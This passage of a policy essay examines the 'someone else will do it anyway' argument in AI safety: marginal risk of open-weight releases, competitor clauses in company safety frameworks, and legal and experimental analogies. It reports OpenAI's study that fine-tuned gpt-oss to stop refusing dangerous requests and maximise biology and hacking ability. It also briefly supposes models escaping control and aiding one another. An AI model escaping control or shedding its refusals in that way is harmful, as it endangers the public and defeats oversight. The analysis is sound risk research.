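A developer can decide only whether to release its own model. If thousands of people already have an equally capable one, withholding the new one protects nobody and may deprive people of something useful. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists many uses for open-weight models, such as letting researchers examine a model's inner workings and letting organisations with sensitive records run a model without sending the records to another company.

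A limit on absolute risk would give strange results here once total risk had passed it. It would forbid even a release that added no risk. It could also forbid a model that lowered the total by helping people fix software faster than attackers could break it. A release that adds no risk is like Glover's chemist taking the weapons job.

Absolute risk is also very hard to estimate. As Williams and colleagues observe, catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about how likely an AI model is to cause one. It is much easier to give two models the same questions and see which does better.

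This is a strong case for allowing true duplicates, which do no harm, but it doesn't apply to the ten releases in the example, because each one made an attack more likely. Anyone defending a 2-point allowance has to argue that each model's benefits outweigh the extra risk, even when the chance of a catastrophe is already 14.5%.

It can also be hard to tell whether a new model merely duplicates an earlier one. Williams and colleagues studied companies that may relax their safeguards when a competitor's are weaker, and some of the doubts they raised apply equally to open releases. An attacker may not know that the earlier model exists, or may find the new one easier to use. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either alone.

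Tse and colleagues try to keep the advantages of marginal comparison while limiting the drift. They would give the most intensive scrutiny to open models that surpass the best closed ones, standard scrutiny to those that match them and lighter scrutiny to those well below. But the best closed models keep improving, so a model that would have faced intensive testing in 2026 might fall well below them by 2028, though it could do just as much damage.

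The framework therefore combines the comparison with fixed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes. Developers are also asked to review periodically whether the trend across releases calls for a different threshold. Z.AI, which publishes the GLM models, helped write the framework, so it helped decide how strict the rules restraining it would be.

### OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions that the company asked beforehand:

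- Could attackers fine-tune the larger model until it reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity? In biology, a High model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.
- Would the release significantly advance what open models could do in biology?

A competitor's release does not change the "High" threshold. The question of whether a new release advances open models uses a post-AI baseline, so the answer depends on what other companies have already published.

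An attacker could alter gpt-oss-120b after OpenAI released it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing. OpenAI kept the altered versions private.

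They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below High, and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Altered gpt-oss and o3, OpenAI's biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others |
| Altered gpt-oss and o3, cybersecurity | Worse overall |
| Altered gpt-oss and o3, biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average |
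| Altered gpt-oss and DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing, SecureBio tests | About 3 to 5 points better |
| Altered gpt-oss and the three open models, OpenAI's biology tests | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
| Unaltered gpt-oss and the three open models, OpenAI's biology tests | On most tests, another open model scored at or near its level |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High capability threshold. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. These findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

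Wallace and colleagues explain that they gave more weight than OpenAI had before to the difference a release would make, because a developer can do so little once the weights are out. The existing open models therefore mattered a good deal. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* instead argues that because nobody can recall an open model, developers should not use one release to justify the next.

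The tests probably overstated the gap between gpt-oss and the other open models, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss for misuse. An attacker who fine-tuned the others might have got more out of them. This strengthens the finding that the marginal risk was small, but it doesn't stop the drift. For instance, both versions of gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Once OpenAI had published gpt-oss, a developer using a post-AI baseline could count that higher score as already available.

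Because the altered model stayed below High, OpenAI did not have to decide whether the comparison with other open models would have been enough by itself to justify release. That decision would be harder for a model that reached High after another open model had already done so.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Whether a release adds much also depends on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. Researchers usually measure the gap as a lag. If the best open model in December performs as well as the best closed model did in June, the lag is six months.

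Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models lagged by around three months on average in overall capability, and its separate analysis of January to May 2026 put the average lag at four months. In October 2026, it found that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber capability index, trailed by six to seven months.

Two government bodies tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to a closed model from February 2026 on cyber tasks and to one from December 2025 overall, which implies lags of about four and six months.

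These organisations used different tests, so their figures don't show a clear trend, but they all put open models months behind closed ones, not years. In April 2026, AISI saw two closed models make some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. If open models lag by four to seven months, they would reach the same level between August and November that year.

The essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that open models' lag of about six months behind closed ones is somewhat reassuring. If closed models are under control, their developers will see a dangerous ability first and can warn everyone else before an open model has it. Z.AI did something similar on a smaller scale with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, it let vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then widened access over the internet, and published the weights only after finishing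 its safety evaluations. These delays help only if people use them to fix software or prepare in other ways.

The lag also makes closed models a very easy baseline to meet. A developer that compares its open model with the best closed one will nearly always find that it adds no risk, because the open model is months behind. But the company behind a closed model keeps some control over its use. Kapoor and colleagues rightly add that safeguards on closed models sometimes fail, so a fair comparison must measure how much protection they give.

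### Two months or seven

If open models are going to catch up anyway, a release may mainly change when a dangerous capability becomes available. Suppose companies A, B, C and D publish comparable models in months 0, 2, 3 and 7. People can use the capability from month 0, when A publishes its model.

| Models withheld | Month the capability arrives | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None |
| A | 2 | 2 months |
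| B | 0 | None |
| C | 0 | None |
| A and B | 3 | 3 months |
| A, B and C | 7 | 7 months |

Withholding A's model alone would have delayed the capability by two months, and withholding B's or C's alone would not have delayed it at all. If all three companies had withheld their models, the delay would have been seven months. If we count only what each company could have changed alone, nobody is responsible for the other five months.

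Parfit's original principle about groups would cover A, B and C, because they form the smallest group that could have kept the capability out of reach until month 7. B and C therefore can't escape responsibility just by showing that A had already released. If we treat D's release as fixed, the Shapley value gives a way to divide the seven months. Only A's model is available for the first two months, so A gets both. A and B split the third month, and all three split the last four. A's share is 2 + ½ + 4/3, or about 3.8 months, while B's is about 1.8 and C's about 1.3.

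Some courts deal with a similar problem in asbestos cases. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have become ill even without the exposure at that mine, but the law in some places would still hold all five operators liable.

The value of a delay depends on the harm it prevents. The blog post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only closed models with good safeguards had that ability. Most of these expected deaths come from a small increase in the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19.

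At that rate, A's two months would cause about 17,000 deaths in expectation, and the full seven months about 58,000. The estimate is very uncertain, and the harm would probably vary from month to month. But if the estimate is even roughly right, "it was coming anyway" is a poor excuse for bringing it forward by two months.

The example assumes that each company would publish on the same date whatever the others did, but real companies react to each other. If B and C had released only because A did, A's restraint would have delayed the capability until month 7. If C would have brought its release forward because A held back, A's restraint might have delayed the capability by only a few weeks. A company deciding whether to publish therefore has to predict its competitors' behaviour, and it has a commercial motive to believe that they are about to release something similar.

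### The unilateralist's curse

A company may also be sincerely wrong about whether its model is safe to publish. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse", a problem that arises when several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, the step happens as soon as one of them thinks it worthwhile. That person will tend to be the most optimistic of the group, who is not necessarily the best informed.

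In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, which makes the others' caution useless.

Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model would do more harm than good, and that each of 14 companies able to release one has an independent 5% chance of misjudging this and going ahead. The chance that all 14 judge correctly is 0.95^14, or about 49%, so there is about a 51% chance that at least one releases the model. With five companies the chance would be 23%, and with 30 it would be 79%.

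Judging each company by the risk it adds can hide this risk, because each extra company adds less than the one before. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* imagined three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first system built determines the outcome, and it has a 90% chance of being fatally misaligned. The chance of disaster is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. The third developer adds less than 3 percentage points, even though it is as reckless as the others.

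The unilateralist's curse applies well to open-weight models, since one developer can release a model and nobody can undo it. Informed people also disagree about what is safe to publish. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* suggests that releasing models with significant bioweapons ability may save more lives than it takes, by helping outside researchers make later and more powerful AI safer. A reader replied that safety researchers had mostly used small open models rather than the largest ones. Even so, the post calls releasing a model that might have this ability "unilateral and aggressive", unless an impartial and legitimate third party made the decision.

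Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's solution is a "principle of conformity". People in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests, and there are several ways to put this into practice:

- They can share their evidence and arguments before anyone acts.
- If they can't talk, each can allow for the fact that their own decision to act matters only if everyone else has held back, which is some evidence that acting is a mistake. To bring the combined risk in the example back down to 5%, each company would have to cut its own chance of error from 5% to about 0.4%.
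- They can defer to a vote or an institution, even if they still think that they are right. If a release needed the agreement of one other company, at least two would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 15%. If it needed a majority of the 14, the chance would be less than one in ten million.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the companies make mistakes independently. AI companies use many of the same tests, so a flaw in one test could mislead all of them. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of a bad release would be 5% however many companies there were, and a vote would not reduce it.

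Deference can also prevent good decisions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg admit that dissidents who acted alone brought about much of what people now regard as progress, and that it isn't clear the world would have been better off if everyone had followed the principle of conformity. The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one party can block a decision. If a release would be beneficial and each of 14 companies has an independent 5% chance of wrongly vetoing it, there is a 51% chance that at least one will.

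Giving AI companies a vote on each other's releases would be especially awkward. A company that sells access to a closed model has a financial reason to oppose a free competitor, and its own decision not to publish weights may be weak evidence that publishing is unsafe. Companies may also disagree because they value different things, and pooling their evidence would not settle that kind of disagreement. A company that fears a few corporations controlling AI might publish a model that another would withhold, even if both expected it to cause the same number of attacks.

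A sincere mistake can still be careless. If 13 other companies have comparable models and none has published the weights, the fourteenth should at least find out why before publishing its own. The others may only be protecting their profits, but one of them may have discovered a danger that the fourteenth company's tests missed.

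## Safety rules that depend on what competitors do

Some AI companies have safety policies that name dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and list the safeguards that a model with those abilities must have. Several of these policies add that the company may weaken its safeguards, or need not adopt stricter ones, if its competitors don't have such safeguards.

This is the replacement argument, "if we don't, someone else will", which Glover's chemist could use to defend taking the weapons job. OpenAI mainly argues that its restraint would achieve little once a rival had released something equally dangerous. Anthropic now makes the stronger claim that restraint could do harm by letting less careful companies take the lead.

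### What the policies allow

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a section on marginal risk, which Williams and colleagues quote in their study of such clauses for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute in London. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own, provided that it:

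- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledges the change publicly;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The requirement to stay stricter than the other developer limits how far safeguards could fall. Two companies that both follow the rule can't keep undercutting each other's safeguards, but a third company that ignores it could lead both to lower theirs to just above its own level.

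Google DeepMind wrote in version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. The company may also adjust the security around a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. The replacement argument is fairly strong here, because a thief has little reason to steal a model's weights if equally good ones are free to download.

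Meta included a but-for test in its February 2025 policy. A model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies published models on the same day and either model alone would be enough for an attack, neither would count as critical, just as neither of Parfit's gunmen passes the but-for test. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice.

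At least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies referred in some way to competitors' models. The first versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies did not.

### Anthropic's new starting point

In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. It widened this exception in October 2024 and kept the change in version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. Under the wider exception, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to, because the extra risk Anthropic added would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

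That exception was in a footnote. The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. An insider concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily think Anthropic had bound itself, although it had always been able to revise the policy.

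Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It presents the risk from AI as a collective action problem, because the outcome depends on many developers and none can secure a good one alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

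The company therefore separates its own plans, which don't depend on what competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The two differ most for AI that could automate the work of large teams of top researchers. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that even users backed by powerful states could not exploit it to cause a catastrophe. Its own, more modest plan is to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of its critical AI development work, and publish reports on the risks, but it does not guarantee any particular level of safety.

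Anthropic also makes promises that depend on its competitors:

- If it clearly leads the field with a model this capable, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will at least match their overall safety, delaying its own work if necessary.
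- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The word "all" makes the promise to match competitors easy to avoid. Suppose five competitors have such models and each has an independent 90% chance of being safe enough. The chance that all five are safe enough is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the promise would often not apply even in a fairly careful industry. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not promised to.

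Version 3.4 has stricter procedures for using the replacement argument. If Anthropic judges the industry's total risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low, it must explain in a report how it compares with competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and another senior official approve the report. When marginal risk plays a "major role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve it. Anthropic does not define "major role", so its managers have some room to decide when they need this additional approval.

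| Policy | Starting point | Effect of a less careful competitor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards required at each capability level | OpenAI may weaken them, but must stay stricter than the competitor |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | Recommended security levels | Google DeepMind may lower security for a model no more capable than less secure public ones |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Safeguards required at each capability level | Anthropic may weaken them and must press for regulation |
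| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | A more modest set of safeguards | Anthropic need not adopt the stricter ones it recommends to the industry |

Anthropic's version 3.4 was still in force in early December 2026, when Anthropic listed it as the latest. Google DeepMind had adopted Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) in April. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the main changes were earlier tracking of risks and tighter security against misuse. A summary by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, indicates that Google DeepMind still thinks its security measures need wide adoption to be fully effective.

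OpenAI's clause also appears to be in force. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise its framework. But its *Path to Astra* shows that it was still applying the framework in September, when it classed Astra as its first model with Critical cybersecurity capability. No replacement seems to have appeared since.

### When weaker safeguards would make no difference

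To use these clauses honestly, a company has to show that a competitor's model is as dangerous as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not add to the total risk. Williams and colleagues think all of this is hard to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not determine whether its own model had passed a threshold. Judging a rival's model is harder still, since the rival may exaggerate what the model can do or keep some safeguards secret. A company that would save money by relaxing its safeguards may also be too quick to believe that its rivals' safeguards are weak.

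Even if the comparison is accurate, the doubts about open models that seem to duplicate earlier ones also apply here. The total risk of deliberate misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues question the first two conditions, since an attacker used to a chatbot on a website may struggle to run an open-weight model. They also think attackers would probably gain something from using both models.

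These conditions matter most when a well-known company copies an obscure one. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and an obscure company's model would provide it. If 70 have heard of the model and 80% of them can get it working, 56 already have the help they want. A well-known company that drops its own safeguards could help the other 44.

The argument is weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes encourages suicide, a second company whose chatbot does the same endangers its own users, however many people the first chatbot has already harmed. The argument is also weak for loss of control over AI systems. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one of two such independent models escapes is nearly 2%, and they might also help each other.

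A blogger who objects to the whole idea of marginal risk compares AI companies to laboratories that work on dangerous viruses. Suppose your laboratory's security is so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. This isn't acceptable just because another laboratory is equally careless. Calculating the marginal risk leads to the same conclusion. One such laboratory has about an 11% chance of starting a pandemic in a year, and two have about a 21% chance between them, so the second adds almost as much risk as the first. The example shows that "others are doing it too" is a bad excuse, but it doesn't show that comparing risks at the margin is a mistake.

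The blogger's complaint about cooperation is harder to answer. A company that calculates its marginal risk treats its competitors' behaviour as fixed, when all the companies could agree to stop. One reader replied that nobody justifies building advanced AI this way, and that people build it because they think their involvement improves the odds of a good future. The blogger answered that the complaint was about accepting marginal risk as a standard, whatever individuals believed. The clauses in company policies support the blogger on this point, though the reader's description fits Anthropic's current reasoning fairly well.

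### Sudden and gradual erosion

Williams and colleagues describe two ways such clauses could lower standards even if every company measured risk perfectly. In one, a single company might abandon its safeguards, and the rest would follow at once to avoid losing business. Suppose five companies each block 95% of dangerous requests and a sixth blocks only half. If the five relax their safeguards until they are just above the sixth's, the share of dangerous requests they let through rises from 5% to nearly 50%. OpenAI's clause would forbid this if the company recognised the increase in total risk, but a company that trusted the replacement argument might not.

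Standards could also slip slowly through small reductions, much as risk built up over the ten releases that each added 1.5 percentage points. But here companies remove protections from models they may already have released.

Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. But the comparison supports the companies' case in one respect, because an aviation regulator can ground the dangerous competitor, so a careful airline doesn't have to choose between lowering its standards and losing its customers.

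### The companies' defence

The case for these clauses is strongest when safeguards are expensive and a competitor has made them nearly useless. A company that spends heavily to stop spies from stealing its model protects the public very little if they can steal an equivalent one from a competitor. The money might do more good if spent on safety research.

A promise that a company won't keep may also be worse than a weaker one that it will. In early 2026 Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, gave a more favourable assessment of Anthropic's rewritten policy than Williams and colleagues had given of competitor clauses in general. They were at first unhappy that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but came to think that the company had only three options:

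1. It could keep the commitment and really pause, and so fall behind.
2. It could keep the commitment and use the exception in the footnote, which would tempt it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.
3. It could drop the commitment, explain why, and do more to inform the public.

They preferred the third. Anthropic has argued that the old policy also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. The new policy requires it to publish its view of the overall risk every three to six months. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards already in place.

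They still had doubts, because Anthropic mostly assesses its own work and a report admitting that the risk is too high will attract less attention than a pause would have. They also thought that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on safety, and that if the problem really is one of collective action, it should push harder for regulation. Finally, they worried that other companies would treat the new policy as permission to weaken their own. This is probably the most serious concern, because weaker policies elsewhere would make Anthropic's fear about its competitors partly self-fulfilling.

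Whether such rules make sense depends largely on whether companies face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by cheating whatever the others do, while in a stag hunt, each prefers to cooperate if the others do but has to trust that they will. The blogger who objects to marginal risk suggested, in reply to a reader, that if building a system carried an enormous risk of killing everyone, including its makers, the situation would probably be a stag hunt. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors makes sense in a stag hunt. But if every company made the same promise and waited for evidence that all the others were safe, they could all wait forever without breaking it.

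Companies have sometimes slowed down without such evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold while it improved its safeguards. On 30 November Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest model, which it may extend in January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A company gives up much less by pausing for a few weeks than for a year, so these pauses don't refute Anthropic's argument, but they do show that a leading company can hold back for a while without losing its place in the field.

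In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), hopes that restraint will spread through a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and others copy them to attract staff and customers. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by staying at the front Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards more powerful AI.

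Amodei's view is hard to reconcile with a simple replacement argument. If competitors copy good behaviour, they may copy bad behaviour too, so a company that relaxes its safeguards can't assume that its choice won't affect what they do next. Amodei wants legislation that could require pauses, and OpenAI likewise favours collective action among developers combined with government intervention in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

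### Asbestos and the other employer

Courts have had to decide whether "someone else's contribution was enough" is a defence. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered workers who developed mesothelioma, an asbestos-related cancer, after more than one employer wrongly exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused the disease, so no worker could satisfy the but-for test against any employer. The judges held each employer liable for materially increasing the risk, since otherwise all of them could have escaped liability by blaming one another.

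The same court ruled in 2006 that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months. A victim can now claim the full amount from any one of the employers, and that employer can then try to recover part of it from the others.

Even a fairly small addition to the risk can be enough for liability. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), asbestos at a factory had added about 18% to the risk a worker already faced from asbestos in the general atmosphere. She would probably have become ill anyway, but the Supreme Court still held the employer liable.

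The problem in these cases was uncertainty about whose asbestos did the damage. The five mines that Williams and colleagues imagined, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease, raise the separate problem of overdetermination. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence American courts, uses a similar example in its third *Restatement of Torts*. Three people independently lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain road, and it rolls over the edge. It took the force of at least two of them to move the car. The Institute treats all three as causes.

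Some courts are stricter. In *Ford Motor Company v. Boomer* (2013), Virginia's Supreme Court required proof that exposure to the defendant's asbestos was sufficient to cause the disease. Under that test, all five mine operators would apparently avoid liability, because no single mine exposed the worker to enough to cause disease.

An AI company therefore can't rely on the defence that another model would have given an attacker the same help. But the employers in the British cases had already broken a duty to protect their workers, and the duty an AI company owes to strangers whom its users attack is less settled. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company would be in a worse position if it had introduced a safeguard and then weakened it to match a competitor, because it would struggle to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the danger.

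### Coal from another mine

Asbestos claims are about harm already done, but fossil fuel companies use the replacement argument to get permission for new projects. They claim that if one mine doesn't open, customers will buy the same amount of coal elsewhere. Lawyers call this market substitution.

A Queensland court found that power stations would burn as much coal with or without the proposed Alpha coal mine, so refusing permission for the mine would not reduce emissions. The state's Court of Appeal let that finding stand in 2016.

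Other courts have been more sceptical. In 2017 a US federal appeals court considered leases covering about two billion tons of coal in Wyoming. The government had assumed that if it refused the leases, other mines would make up the whole shortfall. The court called this irrational, because less supply would raise the price and some customers would then use less coal. In 2019 Brian Preston, chief judge of the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, refused permission for the Rocky Hill mine, partly because of its emissions. He found too little evidence that another mine would take its place. He added that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because some hypothetical project might cause it too.

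To estimate the price effect, suppose that when the price of coal rises by 1%, rival mines produce 0.6% more and customers buy 0.2% less. If one small mine closes, the price rises until these two responses together make up for the lost coal. Customers' cutbacks account for 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or a quarter, of the lost coal, and rivals replace the other three-quarters. So for every four tonnes the mine leaves in the ground, the world burns one tonne less. The replacement argument is entirely right only if customers don't respond to price at all or rivals can expand without limit at the same price.

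A mining company can also make something like Anthropic's stronger claim, that it is keeping out something worse. When Waratah Coal sought approval for a mine in Queensland's Galilee Basin, it argued that its coal would displace lower-quality coal and so wouldn't increase emissions. In 2022 the Land Court rejected this argument and recommended refusing the mine. Any company that makes this claim, including an AI company, needs evidence about what would replace it.

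The argument that someone else would step in was more successful where Shell only resold fuel. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut emissions, including those from its customers, by a net 45% by 2030 compared with 2019. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024, partly because Shell could comply by no longer reselling fuel it bought from others, and another trader would then sell the same fuel. The court still thought Shell had a duty to limit its emissions. The closest AI equivalent of a fuel trader is perhaps a website that hosts another copy of a model many sites already offer.

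The reasoning about prices applies less well to open-weight models. A coal mine's output is limited, whereas anyone who wants a published model can copy it, usually for free. Once an equivalent model is public, it can replace a withheld one almost completely, at least for people who know about it and can run it. Before then, a company that releases a model is relying on a prediction about its rivals, and Preston's demand for evidence seems just as reasonable.

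### Mice and the excuse of not being pivotal

In "Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes" (2020), Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech tested how people behave when their own choice is unlikely to matter. A person is pivotal if their choice changes the result. Some participants decided alone whether to take €10 and let the experimenters kill a mouse, or give up the money to save it. The mice were real laboratory animals, already due to be killed unless a participant saved them.

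Other participants faced the same choice in groups of eight, without knowing what the others had chosen. If even one of the eight took the money, all eight mice died. Nearly 60% of people in the groups were willing to kill, compared with about 46% of those deciding alone.

Taking the money is more tempting in a group because one person's choice rarely changes the outcome. If each of the other seven has a 46% chance of taking the money, the chance that all seven refuse is 0.54^7, or about 1.3%. Taking it therefore kills 8 × 0.013, or about 0.1 mice in expectation, compared with one mouse for someone deciding alone. But the groups did far more harm overall. Even if people had been no more willing to kill in groups than alone, more than 99% of groups would have lost all eight mice, whereas people deciding alone saved over half of theirs.

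The researchers also asked participants how likely they thought they were to be pivotal, and these beliefs largely explained the difference. A second experiment, with charity instead of mice, gave similar results, and the effect grew when people repeated the task. Still, about 40% of those in the mouse groups gave up €10 for almost no chance of saving anything, so they evidently didn't think being replaceable made it all right to take part.

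In the experiment, one person was enough to kill all the mice, much as any one of several companies can make an open-weight model available to everyone. But unlike companies, the participants couldn't talk to each other or make an agreement, and they didn't have to defend their choices to employees or regulators. The experiment shows that the excuse that someone else would do it anyway changes how some people behave, but it can't show how much that excuse affects a company's board.

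Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested the excuse more directly in "The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets" (2023). They found that people were more inclined to act selfishly when someone else would otherwise do so, but only if no social norm clearly condemned the act. AI companies don't yet have a settled norm about when to hold back a dangerous model, so the argument that a competitor would release one anyway may influence them more than it would influence companies in an older industry. Writing this argument into policies could also make such a norm harder to establish.

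## Training compute spread over many actors

Many separate actors can contribute compute to a single model. Some knowingly pool their machines to train it, while others fine-tune a published model one after another without coordinating. Either way, each contributor can point out that their own share of the compute was small.

### How a pooled run works

Developers normally train large models on thousands of chips in one place, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 in the usual way over home connections would take about 5,000 years. Pooling machines over the internet became practical when researchers found ways for them to work independently for longer and exchange much less data.

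The largest pooled run that anyone has completed appears to be the one that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe. It produced a language model with 72 billion parameters. Anyone with suitable machines could join, whereas earlier runs by the companies Prime Intellect and Nous Research admitted only approved participants. Each round of training had five steps:

1. Every participant began with an identical copy of the model and an assigned portion of the training text.
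2. For 20 minutes, each participant trained their copy alone.
3. Each then worked out how far every parameter had moved, kept only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096 and rounded them off. This made the update more than 146 times smaller. The participant saved what this left out and carried most of it over to the next round.
4. Participants uploaded their updates to online storage. A checking system called Gauntlet tested a sample to see whether they made the model better at predicting text, and looked for signs that anyone had copied someone else's work. It selected up to 20 updates.
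5. All the participants downloaded the selected updates, averaged them and applied the result to their own copies, so that the copies matched again. Exchanging the data took about 70 seconds.

The run used about 1.1 trillion tokens. An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 accounts contributed over the whole run. The organisers expected each participant to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, which Cruz says in *Orion-100B* cost about $50 an hour to rent. Cruz, who works on a competing system, says that almost no one can join on those terms.

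Another design splits up the model itself, so people can take part with much cheaper machines. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided a model with 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages, and each contributor's machine held only one. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, most of them with consumer graphics chips.

Cruz's own Orion-100B had more parameters than Covenant-72B, but the team stopped training it after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth as many as Covenant-72B was trained on. The team had apparently rented the 48 chips itself, so the training run was one actor using scattered machines.

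### Distance from the largest models

A common rough estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. For Covenant-72B this gives 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The largest pooled runs at the end of 2025 were roughly this size, and Epoch AI found then that the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4, had used about 1,000 times as much compute.

The compute used in pooled training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for the largest conventional runs. If both trends continued, pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that their organisers could attract enough machines to do so this decade. Pooled runs could still become much larger than they have been. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to carry out about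 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, some 40 times as many as training Covenant-72B required.

Covenant-72B is about as capable as models from a few years earlier. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought that people would have been pleased to use such a model in 2023 or 2024. Anyone can already download much stronger open-weight models, so pooled training has probably not yet made any new dangerous ability available.

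### A tonne of carbon or a common project

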